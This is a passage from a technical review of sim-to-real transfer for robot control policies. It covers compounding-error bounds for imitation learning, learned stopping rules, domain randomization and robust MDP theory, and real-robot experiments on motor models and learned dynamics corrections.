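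Chunking suits the arm because its policy outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. That controller makes the system stable even when the policy isn't reading the state. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance. When the test environment differs from training, chunking also prevents the policy from correcting for the mismatch until the chunk ends.

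### Why discrete actions are easier

In board games and text, where a policy chooses among discrete actions, errors compound far more slowly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon T, like the earlier limit of T²p mistakes for a policy that errs with probability p per step. Like the simulation lemma, this bound holds whether or not the system is stable.

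They also proposed training in which the learned policy gradually takes over from the expert, so that the expert's actions in the policy's own states become part of the data. This gave stronger guarantees and better results in a racing game and in *Mario Bros.*

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, describe a stronger bound that Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most roughly T·log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The loss as a share of the maximum return therefore needn't rise with the length of the task.

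Both bounds require the learned action to exactly match the expert's most of the time, which practically never happens with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth function of one number from n exact samples. The typical error can be as small as 1/n, but the probability of an exact match is still zero. A policy whose actions are always off by 0.001 therefore counts as wrong at every step, which makes the bounds useless.

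One remedy is to round each action to one of a limited number of values, as many vision-language-action models do. Exact matches are then possible, but rounding moves the robot slightly off course, and more recordings don't remove that error. Cao and Xie prove that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the rounded policy is smooth, meaning that it gives each rounded action nearly the same probability in nearby states. They also show that an ordinary Lipschitz condition isn't enough, because a Lipschitz policy can imitate a Lipschitz expert and still have exponentially growing errors. Rounding to evenly spaced values tends to meet the smoothness requirement better than learned rounding schemes, which can be accurate on the expert's data but still change abruptly between nearby states.

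### Policies that know when to stop

A policy that can't always avoid large errors may be able to stop before they occur. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this in *Learning When to Stop*, where the training and test environments may differ in any way in their starting states and dynamics. The learning algorithm receives recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the expert's states in the test environment.

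The program must produce a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its cost before it stops should be at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same period. No such guarantee is possible without the option to stop, because the test may consist entirely of states for which no recording shows the right action.

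The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions. It runs one of them and uses a few others as validators, stopping as soon as any validator would act differently. In the two-system example, both experts' policies match the recordings, but they choose different actions whenever p isn't zero. If the algorithm ran one with the other as a validator, it would stop at the first displacement, before the policy could amplify it.

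The real expert is one of the candidates, but the program can't identify it. So for every candidate, the validators must object at least as early as that candidate would on most of the test recordings. A few validators are enough, because among 20 policies drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that a particular one objects before all the others is at most 1 in 20. Goel and colleagues use this bound to derive a guarantee for every candidate, and the number of validators needed doesn't depend on the horizon or the number of candidates.

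The number of recordings needed also depends on the horizon only through the maximum cost and the number of candidates, but it is still large. With a million candidate policies, their formula gives about 2.1 million recordings from each environment as enough to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the policy stops in at most 10 percent of training episodes and that its excess cost in the test is at most 10 percent of the maximum. Halving both limits quadruples the number. For policies that choose actions at random, the bound requires 16 times as many training recordings, and at least eightfold growth is provably unavoidable for algorithms that pick a policy from the candidates.

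The guarantee for deterministic policies also requires them to agree exactly, which is a problem when actions are continuous. Two separately trained networks almost never output exactly the same torque, so the policy would stop almost immediately. For stochastic policies, the algorithm instead adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a budget.

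The experiments used a practical approximation and only 30 training recordings per task. When the policy stopped, an expert trained in both environments took over. The table shows by what fraction these handovers narrowed the gap in test return between the expert and the policy that never stopped.

| Task | Change in the test | Gap recovered | Training episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
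| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motors at 40% torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures show that the rule could detect an unfamiliar environment in time without raising many false alarms in the familiar one. They don't show that the learned policy did well in the test, because a policy that handed over at once would recover the whole gap. Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only on the pendulum. On the other four tasks, randomly chosen validators did about as well.

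Smaller changes were harder to detect. With the walker's motors at 60 percent torque, or in wind, the method recovered only 11 to 14 percent of the gap. When the walker was shoved once at the start, the method recovered none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training.

After a large change, the policy may stop in nearly every test episode. Goel and colleagues prove a limit on how often it stops, based on the total variation distance between the expert's state trajectories in the two environments. For nearly deterministic physics, that distance is often close to 1, so the limit rules out little. The method also requires recordings of an expert in the test environment, which may not exist before the policy is first used there. It assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty, but in one version of Space Invaders, handing over late was worse than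 never handing over. Similarly, a walking robot can't safely stop in the middle of a stride.

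## What does theory guarantee for a policy moved from simulation to reality?

Theory can bound how much reward a policy loses when it moves from simulation to reality, but nearly every guarantee assumes that the real system belongs to a set of environments engineers specified in advance. Some methods train the policy to do well on average across this set, and others train it to do well in the worst one.

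### Two meanings of "sim-to-real gap"

Engineers usually use "sim-to-real gap" to mean the performance gap described earlier, the difference between one policy's returns in simulation and in reality. This report calls that difference *transfer loss*, which is clearer in this context. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between the trained policy's return in reality and that of the best possible policy there. This report calls that difference the *optimality gap*.

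A policy's transfer loss can be small while its optimality gap is large, and vice versa. A policy that acts at random may have no transfer loss, but its optimality gap is large. If a simulator overstates the speed of every gait, even the policy that performs best in reality has a transfer loss.

The two are related, however. Let J_sim and J_real be a policy's returns in simulation and in reality, and let Δ be the largest difference between them, in either direction, for any policy. If π is the best policy in simulation and π* is the best in reality, then the optimality gap of π is

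J_real(π*) − J_real(π) = [J_real(π*) − J_sim(π*)] + [J_sim(π*) − J_sim(π)] + [J_sim(π) − J_real(π)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π is the best policy in simulation. The other two are each at most Δ, so the optimality gap is at most 2Δ. If training stopped 3 points short of the best simulated return, the gap is at most 2Δ + 3.

The gap can be as large as 2Δ. Suppose a fast gait and a careful gait both earn 100 in simulation, and training happens to produce the fast one. In reality, the fast gait earns 90 and the careful one 110. Each return changed by 10, but the robot earns 20 less than it would with the careful gait.

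Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, combine this argument with a version of the simulation lemma. With a probability mismatch of 0.02 and 100 undiscounted steps that each earn between 0 and 1, the tightest form of the lemma limits the transfer loss to 37, and therefore the optimality gap to 73. Measuring the trained policy's transfer loss wouldn't establish the second limit, because Δ must also cover π*, which nobody has available to measure. If Δ comes from a bound based on the growth factor ν, the result compares the trained policy only with policies smooth enough for that ν.

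### Training on many simulators at once

*Domain randomization* trains a policy on many simulators, drawing friction, mass and other properties at random at the start of each episode. In Chen and colleagues' model, M simulators share the same states, actions, reward and starting state but have different dynamics. The real system is one of them, but nobody knows which. Each training episode uses a randomly chosen simulator, and the policy doesn't observe which one it is. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over all M simulators, though actual training may not.

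A policy with a high average return across simulators could still have a poor return in the one that matches reality. To limit this shortfall, Chen and colleagues compare the trained policy with a *base policy* whose optimality gap is at most C in every simulator. The trained policy's average return is at least as high, so its average gap is also at most C, and its gaps in all M simulators add up to at most M·C. Since no gap can be negative, the gap in the real system is at most M·C. With ten simulators and C = 5, the trained policy's return in the real system is at most 50 below the optimum.

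It is enough to prove that a good base policy exists, because no robot has to run it. The proofs therefore construct a policy that does well in every simulator without being given the simulator's identity in advance.

### Why the policy needs memory

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a charging station and 0 elsewhere. It has a red button and a green button. In one simulator, red always takes it to the station or keeps it there, and green takes it away. In the other simulator, the buttons' effects are reversed.

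Any fixed rule that uses only the robot's current position earns at most about half of the possible reward in at least one of the two simulators. A policy with memory can press red once, observe where the robot ends up, and press the correct button from then on, so over 1,000 steps it loses at most 1 point instead of about 500.

Engineers often implement this memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network's parameters stay fixed during the test, but its behavior can adapt to the environment.

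Chen and colleagues' first theorem covers simulators that are clearly different. For any two of them, there must be some state and action for which the next-state probabilities differ by at least δ, adding up the absolute differences. The base policy goes to such a state, tries the action many times, and discards whichever simulator fits the results less well. After M − 1 comparisons only one simulator is left, and the base policy follows the best policy for it. Up to a constant factor, the resulting limit on the trained policy's optimality gap is

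D·M³·log(MH)·log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴.

Here H is the horizon, S is the number of states, and D is the *diameter*, the largest average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another. The bound grows only as the cube of the logarithm of H, because the policy stops losing reward once it has identified its environment. Fickinger and colleagues tightened the proof to show that the bound grows as the logarithm of H.

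### When simulators are hard to tell apart

If two simulators are nearly identical, δ is tiny and this bound is enormous. But confusing them also costs little. As a rough guide, suppose that acting on the wrong simulator costs δ per step and that telling the two apart takes 1/δ² steps. In an episode of 10,000 steps, the loss is:

| δ | Steps needed to tell them apart | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
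| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

The loss is largest, at about √H, when the difference is about 1/√H, which is just too small to detect before the episode ends.

Chen and colleagues' second theorem shows that, without any condition on δ, the optimality gap is at most of the order of D·√(M³·H·log(MH)). The base policy acts as if it were in the most rewarding simulator it hasn't yet ruled out, and discards it when the simulator's predictions are wrong by more than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of simulators, no policy can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(DMH).

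So an episode four times as long roughly doubles the total loss and halves the loss per step. The simulation lemma's bound for a policy without memory instead grows with the square of the horizon until it approaches the maximum return. But the new bound is useful only for very long episodes. With ten simulators, a diameter of 10 and a hidden constant of 1, it falls below the maximum return only after about 1.7 million steps, or 3.7 hours of walking for Walker2D.

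The theorems also require a finite diameter, which means the robot must be able to recover from any mistake. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to a robot choosing among M doors. Only one door leads to reward, a different one in each simulator, and the robot can't come back out. Even the best policy has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it gets no reward. A robot arm can usually move back to where it was, but a walking robot that can't get up after a fall doesn't meet the finite-diameter requirement.

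### Drawing parameters from a continuous range

Engineers usually draw a parameter such as friction from a continuous range, so the chance of drawing the exact real value is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the trained policy's return changes gradually between simulators close to the real system. If p is the probability of drawing a simulator within a small distance e of reality, the limit on the gap becomes

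C/p + L·e,

where L limits how quickly the return changes with that distance. As before, C is the base policy's largest gap, and it grows roughly as √H. Without gradual change, the gap can be proportional to H.

If a tenth of the friction range is close enough to the real value, 1/p is 10, the same as with ten separate simulators. If ten independent parameters each have a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, 1/p is ten billion. Randomizing more parameters over wider ranges makes the set more likely to include the real system, but it also weakens the guarantee.

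These theorems assume finitely many states and actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, points out that the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomization all require at least a finite set of actions, while most robots have continuous actions.

Other kinds of guarantee exist for continuous actions. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems whose parameters are estimated from data. If the distribution of simulators is well chosen, the controller's excess cost eventually falls at the fastest possible rate as data accumulate. Robust control, which means designing for the worst plausible system, can produce an overly cautious controller, but it works better with little data because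 it can stabilize a system from rough estimates. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), by the same researchers, proves that a standard training method finds the best controller for a sample of such systems, provided they aren't too different from one another. This makes Chen and colleagues' assumption of perfect training reasonable for these systems.

### Fitting the simulators to recorded data

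Uniform randomization ignores any data that engineers already have from the real machine. *Offline domain randomization*, which Fickinger and colleagues analyze, uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters, choosing the mean and spread that maximize

Σ log E[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)].

The sum runs over the recorded transitions. P_ξ is the probability of the recorded next state in a simulator with parameters ξ, and E averages it over the fitted distribution. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from that distribution.

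For example, suppose a robot's foot slipped on 30 of 100 recorded steps. This record is about 17 times as likely in a simulator with a slip probability of 0.3 as in one with 0.2, and about 9 times as likely as in one with 0.4. With 300 slips in 1,000 steps, the record is over a billion times as likely at 0.3 as at either 0.2 or 0.4.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the recordings accumulate, the fitted mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. They require that:

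- the next-state probabilities change continuously with the parameters and have an upper limit;
- the search covers a bounded range of parameters that includes the true ones;
- every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution;
- only the true parameters, with no spread, reproduce the real next-state probabilities.

Under these conditions, the probability that the error exceeds any given size goes to zero. If each transition's log-probability is also Lipschitz continuous in the distribution's mean and spread, the estimate converges with probability 1.

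The conditions require smoothness in the parameters, not in the state, so they allow contact forces that change abruptly as the state changes. Slightly more friction usually changes the chance of a slip only slightly, even if the slip is sudden. But the conditions exclude a deterministic simulator. If the simulated mass is wrong by even a gram, such a simulator would generally give the recorded next state a probability of zero, so engineers have to add noise to its predictions.

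The last condition is so strict that even the slipping-foot example violates it. The estimator averages over simulators separately for each transition, so an even mixture of simulators with slip probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 predicts a slip 30 percent of the time and fits the record exactly as well as the correct simulator. Recordings can also be uninformative. For example, a robot that stands still provides no evidence about sliding friction. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the estimate converges only to the set of distributions that fit the data equally well.

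If the method works, the guarantee improves by up to a factor of M. Under uniform randomization, the correct simulator has a probability of 1/M, so the limit on the gap is M·C. If the fitted distribution gives that simulator a probability of at least 1/2, the limit is 2C. With 100 simulators, the limit therefore falls from 100C to 2C. The theorem guarantees this result with enough recordings, but it doesn't give the number needed.

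In practice, the distribution's spread can shrink while its mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore modify DROPO, an existing method of this kind, by adding a bonus for keeping the distribution wide. They tested it on a simulated robot arm by estimating four masses, the largest 167 kilograms. With 20 recordings, the bonus reduced the distance between the estimated and true masses from 6.19 to 1.44 kilograms, and with 40 it reduced the distance from 3.35 to 2.28. They did not compare policies trained with these estimates.

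### Turning disagreement into a penalty

A good average return is not enough if the robot must also avoid collisions or falls. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, therefore separate the reward from a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, which must stay within a budget. They bound the transfer loss for this cost:

C_real ≤ C_sim + γ·L_C·W/(1 − γ).

C_real is the policy's expected total cost in reality, and C_sim is its average cost over the randomized simulators. W is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, over the states and actions the policy encounters in simulation. L_C is an upper bound on how fast the expected future cost in reality changes with the state. This is Jiang's bound on lost return with cost in place of reward, and L_C can likewise be very large if the real closed loop amplifies errors.

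With γ = 0.99, L_C = 2 and W = 0.001, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.2. A policy that just meets its cost budget in simulation may therefore exceed it in reality. Adding a penalty in training wherever the simulator is inaccurate could prevent this, but W and L_C can't be known without data from the real system.

SPiDR estimates the inaccuracy from disagreement among simulators. At each step, it predicts the next state with several randomly drawn simulators, adds up the variances of the predicted coordinates, multiplies the total by a constant λ, and adds the result to the cost. If three simulators predict speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is 0.01. If they all predict 1.0, there is no penalty. The policy learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends strongly on the uncertain parameters.

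As and colleagues prove that a policy meeting the budget with the penalty included also meets it in reality, if the penalty is large enough to cover the true mismatch everywhere. A single λ may not ensure this. When the simulators are ten times closer together, their variance is a hundred times smaller, but their distance to reality may be only ten times smaller.

SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with five real trials for the car and ten for the Go1. Ordinary domain randomization stayed within the safety budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the domain randomization policy drove faster and often overshot its target. RAMU, a method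 designed for robustness, followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial.

On three simulated walking tasks, eight simulators per prediction were enough to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

### Preparing for the worst environment

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the average over environments with the worst case. Engineers specify a set of possible dynamics and look for a policy whose lowest return over that set is as high as possible. Researchers describe this as a game against an opponent, called nature, that picks the dynamics.

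Suppose a fast gait earns 1 per step and a careful gait earns 0.8, and a fall ends all reward. The fast gait's chance of falling at each step is between 0.1 and 1 percent, and the careful gait's is between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. At γ = 0.99, the expected returns are:

| Gait | Lowest risk of falling | Highest risk of falling |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 91 | 50 |
| Careful | 73 | 67 |

A robust method chooses the careful gait, which guarantees a return of 67. If the real risk turns out to be the lowest, the robot earns 18 points less than it could have.

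For longer tasks, the guaranteed return V from each state s follows a recursion:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(u)·V(u)].

U(s, a) is the set of next-state probabilities that nature may choose after action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states u. If nature may change the probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.1, it moves a probability of 0.1 from the best next state to the worst. For three next states worth 100, 50 and 0, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this lowers the average value from 65 to 55. Whatever the initial guess for V, each round of the recursion multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 920 rounds are enough to reduce an error of 100 to 0.01.

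The recursion assumes that nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. In a weaker version, nature chooses them once for each state, before the action is selected, and the best policy may have to act at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that standard algorithms can be adapted to compute efficiently under both versions.

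Rectangularity can make a policy far too cautious. Suppose a robot alternates between climbing a ramp, which works only with high friction, and sliding a box, which works only with low friction. If both surfaces are the same material, the robot succeeds half the time whatever the friction is. But a rectangular set also includes the case where friction is low on the ramp and high under the box, so the guaranteed success rate is zero. Memory, which was essential for domain randomization, doesn't raise the guaranteed return here because the friction in one place is no evidence about the friction elsewhere.

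### Does robustness require more data?

Learning a robust policy can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary one. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) summarizes the best possible rates for S states, A actions and a policy within ε of the best return. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary reinforcement learning needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. If nature can change the probabilities by a total variation distance of up to σ, the robust version needs

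SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) · min(1/σ, 1/(1 − γ)).

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formulas give ten billion samples for the ordinary problem and one billion for the robust one at σ = 0.1. The robust problem needs fewer partly because the worst-case dynamics can send the robot to the worst state with probability σ at every step. An advantage from being in a good state then lasts only about 1/σ = 10 steps instead of 100, so there is less to estimate.

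The number of samples needed depends on how one defines the set of possible dynamics. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies long-run average reward when σ is only an upper limit on how much the dynamics can vary, and they may vary less in some states. It proves that every algorithm needs at least on the order of SA(h + σh²)/ε² samples, where h limits how much the starting state can matter under the best robust policy. At h = 100 and σ = 0.1, the σh² term is ten times the h term.

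Most of these results are for finitely many states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for continuous states and certain rectangular uncertainty sets. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

### When the real system is outside the set

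If no simulator matches reality exactly, Chen and colleagues' theorems don't apply directly, but the argument for the factor of 2 still works with the closest simulator in the set. The optimality gap in reality is at most the gap in that simulator plus twice the largest transfer loss between it and reality. For nearly deterministic physics, a useful bound on the transfer loss has to be based on distances between states, and that bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. Adapting to the environment doesn't remove the transfer loss term, and a policy trained to recognize only the simulators in the set may settle on the wrong one.

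Offline domain randomization has a similar problem. More data brings the fitted distribution closer to the best available approximation, but doesn't remove the mismatch between that approximation and reality. Fickinger and colleagues show that this mismatch can add as much as 2H²Δ_P to the optimality gap, where H is the number of steps and Δ_P is the largest total variation distance between the fitted and real next-state probabilities. (Their theorem has 4H²Δ_P, but the proof gives the smaller figure.) For 100 steps, this term exceeds the maximum return once Δ_P is above 0.005.

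SPiDR's penalty can fail when all the simulators share the same error. If none of them models a loose joint, they may all predict the same wrong next state, and the penalty will be zero despite the error. Still, SPiDR sometimes works in environments outside its set of simulators. In a simulated version of the race car task, the test environment included effects missing from the training simulator, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the safety budget.

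The guarantee on a robust policy's return also no longer holds if the real dynamics are outside the uncertainty set, and enlarging the set doesn't always help. If the set is defined by a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the simulator's probabilities, any event with zero probability in the simulator has zero probability in every model in the set, however large the limit is. For example, if the motor never fails in the simulator, training doesn't prepare the policy for a motor failure.

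*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids assuming such a set by testing each new policy on data from the real system before using it. A policy already known to be safe runs on the real machine to collect the data. For each recorded run, the method, Dejavu, compares how likely the new and old policies were to choose the recorded actions, and weights the run's cost accordingly. The new policy replaces the old one only if a cautious estimate of its cost is below the limit. Dejavu also keeps the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy below a fixed level, however many updates follow. An inaccurate simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but the test may need more real data.

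However, the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely than the old one to choose each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The guarantee requires a known upper limit on these weights, and the test needs more data when that limit is higher. So in practice, each new policy has to stay close to the one it replaces.

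## What reduces the error on real systems?

On real robots, the best-tested remedies are more accurate motor models and policies that correct errors as they arise. Each remedy acts on one or more of the quantities in the bounds. A better model of the robot lowers the one-step mismatch ζ, and more careful placement lowers the initial mismatch ε. Feedback and adaptation slow the growth of errors, and frequent fresh starts give errors less time to grow. Most robot studies apply several remedies at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helps. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) point out that measuring the effect of one remedy requires experiments that change only that remedy.

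### Getting the motors right

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, ran such an experiment on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. They trained it to trot in a standard simulator, in the same simulator with random pushes, and in a version that combined the pushes with a better motor model and realistic delays. For each version they trained 100 policies and ran the best three on the real robot, three times each. All the chosen policies did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did about as well on the robot. Random pushes alone weren't enough. The motor model also failed without the delays, and the delays failed without the motor model. (In other tests, pushing the simulated robot and randomizing its physical parameters had similar effects.)

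The improved model includes the way a real motor's torque levels off at high currents. With a simpler model, policies that worked in simulation often left the real robot sinking to the floor or unable to lift its feet.

The delays matter because the policy acts on old information. On Minitaur, sensor readings reached the policy 15 to 19 milliseconds late. A delay can make errors grow faster as well as add to ζ. In the earlier cart example, the policy uₜ = −0.7xₜ halves the error at every step. If it reads the position two steps late, so that uₜ = −0.7xₜ₋₂, the cart swings back and forth across the mark, and the swings grow by about 6 percent per step.

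Engineers can also learn the motor model from data. He and Xu describe a 2019 study in which Hwangbo and colleagues replaced a simulator's motor formula with a neural network. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the four-legged robot ANYmal without further training and could get it back on its feet after a fall.

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, return to estimating physical parameters, which is called *system identification*. They hang the robot in the air and swing all its joints back and forth at gradually rising frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters and search for the values that best reproduce the recorded joint angles. A robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot.

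Measuring the assembled robot helps reduce the error. For one hip joint of a robot called Tytan, the fitted inertia was about four times the value expected from the motor's parts alone. With the fitted values, real and simulated joint angles nearly overlapped, and they still matched when the researchers changed the gains of the joint controllers. Policies trained this way ran on three main robots and more than ten others. Training varied the ground friction, terrain and pushes, but not the robot's dynamics. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) lists several earlier robots that also worked without randomized dynamics. Because the fit uses legs swinging in the air, it can't correct errors in the simulated contact forces.

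### Watching the error grow

A robot's final success rate doesn't show how its error grew, so researchers replay its recorded actions in a simulator and compare the simulated motion with the real one moment by moment. On a wheeled TIAGo robot driving simple shapes, *Integration of the TIAGo Robot into Isaac Sim with Mecanum Drive Modeling* (2025) found only a slight buildup of error. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that this comparison is harder for legged robots, because small differences in the starting state or the parameters soon drive the two motions apart. Researchers can periodically reset the simulator to the real robot's state, but that requires precise measurements of the body's position. The paper instead compares how often each sensor reading occurs over a long run, ignoring the order of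 events.

*ASAP* (2025) measured how error grew over one second on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, using a second simulator in place of reality. The method learns a correction to the robot's actions. For each recorded step, it puts the simulated robot in the recorded state, applies the recorded action plus a correction, and gives a higher reward the closer the robot gets to the next recorded state. For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction weakens the simulated leg movements. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator and runs on the real robot without the correction.

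The table shows the average error in the position of the body parts, in millimeters, when the researchers replayed recorded actions.

| Simulator | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Fitted physical parameters | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| Learned correction to the next state | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 |
| Learned correction to the action (ASAP) | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 |

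ASAP's correction made no difference to the error after 0.25 seconds but had cut it by more than half after 1 second. Between 0.5 and 1 second, the uncorrected error grew 2.4-fold, faster than it would under a steady drift, while the corrected error grew 1.4-fold. Three time points are too few to tell whether the uncorrected error grew exponentially.

On the real G1, the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, because a full-body correction needed more than 400 recorded motions. The motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. With 100 recordings, the average tracking error fell from 61 to 50 millimeters for a kick and from 159 to 112 for a basketball celebration that the recordings didn't include.

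*QuadVerse* (2026) shows that a learned correction can also be wrong when the simulated ground differs from the real terrain. The researchers used a simulator to replay motions that a real four-legged robot had made on uneven ground. A correction learned on a flat simulated floor reduced the average joint error from 0.127 to 0.064 radians, but it overcompensated when the feet met uneven ground. The error fell to 0.043 radians when the simulated ground matched the real terrain. Policies trained further in the corrected simulator had 47 percent less trajectory error on the real robot.

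### Forces the robot can't sense

Some mismatches come from things the robot's sensors don't detect. Yao, Chang and Chen (2026), in *World Translation*, put a loose ball in a box mounted on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The same sensor readings and action can lead to different next states, depending on where the ball is. A model that predicts the next state from sensor readings alone has to average over the possibilities, and past readings may not help if the ball hits a wall without warning.

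A simulator tracks the ball, although its physics are inaccurate. The method therefore runs one simulated step and summarizes the effect of the hidden forces as a short list of numbers. It converts these numbers to what they would be on the real robot and uses the result to correct the simulated next state. It learns the conversion from separate simulated and real recordings, because nobody can repeat a real motion with the ball in exactly the same place.

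Yao and colleagues recorded 20 minutes of data on the real robot and used it to adapt a policy. They tested every policy on the robot with the same series of turning commands. The error in turning speed was 0.25 radians per second for the original policy and 0.18 for the adapted one. Further training with domain randomization raised the error to 0.33. The adapted policy was no steadier than the original and used slightly more power. The reported results don't include the variation between runs.

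The researchers measured error growth only in simulation. World Translation's predictions were the most accurate of five methods for about 30 steps. By step 50, about 2 percent of its predicted runs had reached impossible heights or speeds, compared with about 20 percent for a model that used only the current readings and action. The method can't correct for anything the simulator leaves out completely, such as a ball, because it has nothing to convert.

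### When a closer match gives a worse policy

A simulator that reproduces recorded motions more accurately doesn't always produce a better policy. In *ASAP*'s comparison, a learned correction to the next state gave the smallest error in joint positions relative to the body after one second, 21.5 millimeters compared with 43.5 for the uncorrected simulator. But policies trained further with that correction completed only 67 percent of the hardest motions in one test simulator, while the original policies completed all of them. Fitting physical parameters also made the simulator reproduce recorded motions slightly more accurately, but it raised the policy's tracking error on the hardest motions from 148 to 165 millimeters.

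A likely reason is that recordings cover only the states the old policy visited. Further training takes the policy to other states, where the correction may be wrong and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows an extreme case with a model of a two-legged robot learned from a single policy's data. The model predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in an accurate simulator.

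More varied data largely solved the problem. Dai and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed at 40,000 steps and changed only the number of policies that produced it. On a scale where 1 is roughly full performance, the adapted policy's return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

They then tested the method on a real TRON 1, a 19-kilogram robot that walks on two small point feet. It had to carry 15 kilograms or walk on an oiled plastic sheet, both outside its original training conditions. For each task, they collected about 30 minutes of data with 20 different policies, fitted the learned model to it and trained the policy further inside the model. The original policy failed all five trials on each task, while the adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the oiled sheet.

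The improvement is large, but four successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. Such small samples are common in the field. Of the 185 claims that He and Xu graded, only 15 both isolated what had been transferred and reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replications.

### Measure first, or randomize?

Engineers with little time on the real robot can use that time to estimate the robot's parameters, or accept a rough estimate and train over a wide range around it. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared these options on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length they hid from the training program. They varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomized range from zero to 50 percent either side of the estimate. They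 ran training ten times for each of the 25 combinations.

A policy trained on the initial guess, without measurements, had an average return of −771. Ten measurement runs raised the average to −344, and fifty raised it only to −337. After fifty runs, the error in the estimated mass and length was still more than half that of the initial guess, so a good policy didn't require an accurate estimate.

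Randomizing masses and lengths during training was not a substitute for measuring them. A policy trained over the full plausible range, which included the true values, scored −749. Once any measurements were available, the best policies were those trained on the estimate alone, and training over the widest range lowered the return by 165 to 198 points.

Measurement had an advantage in this test because the simulator could match the hidden pendulum exactly when given the right mass and length. Rizvi and Tomar say that randomization may be more useful when no choice of parameters makes the simulator match the system. They also cite a 2021 study of robot navigation by Truong and colleagues, in which a less realistic simulator led to better transfer.

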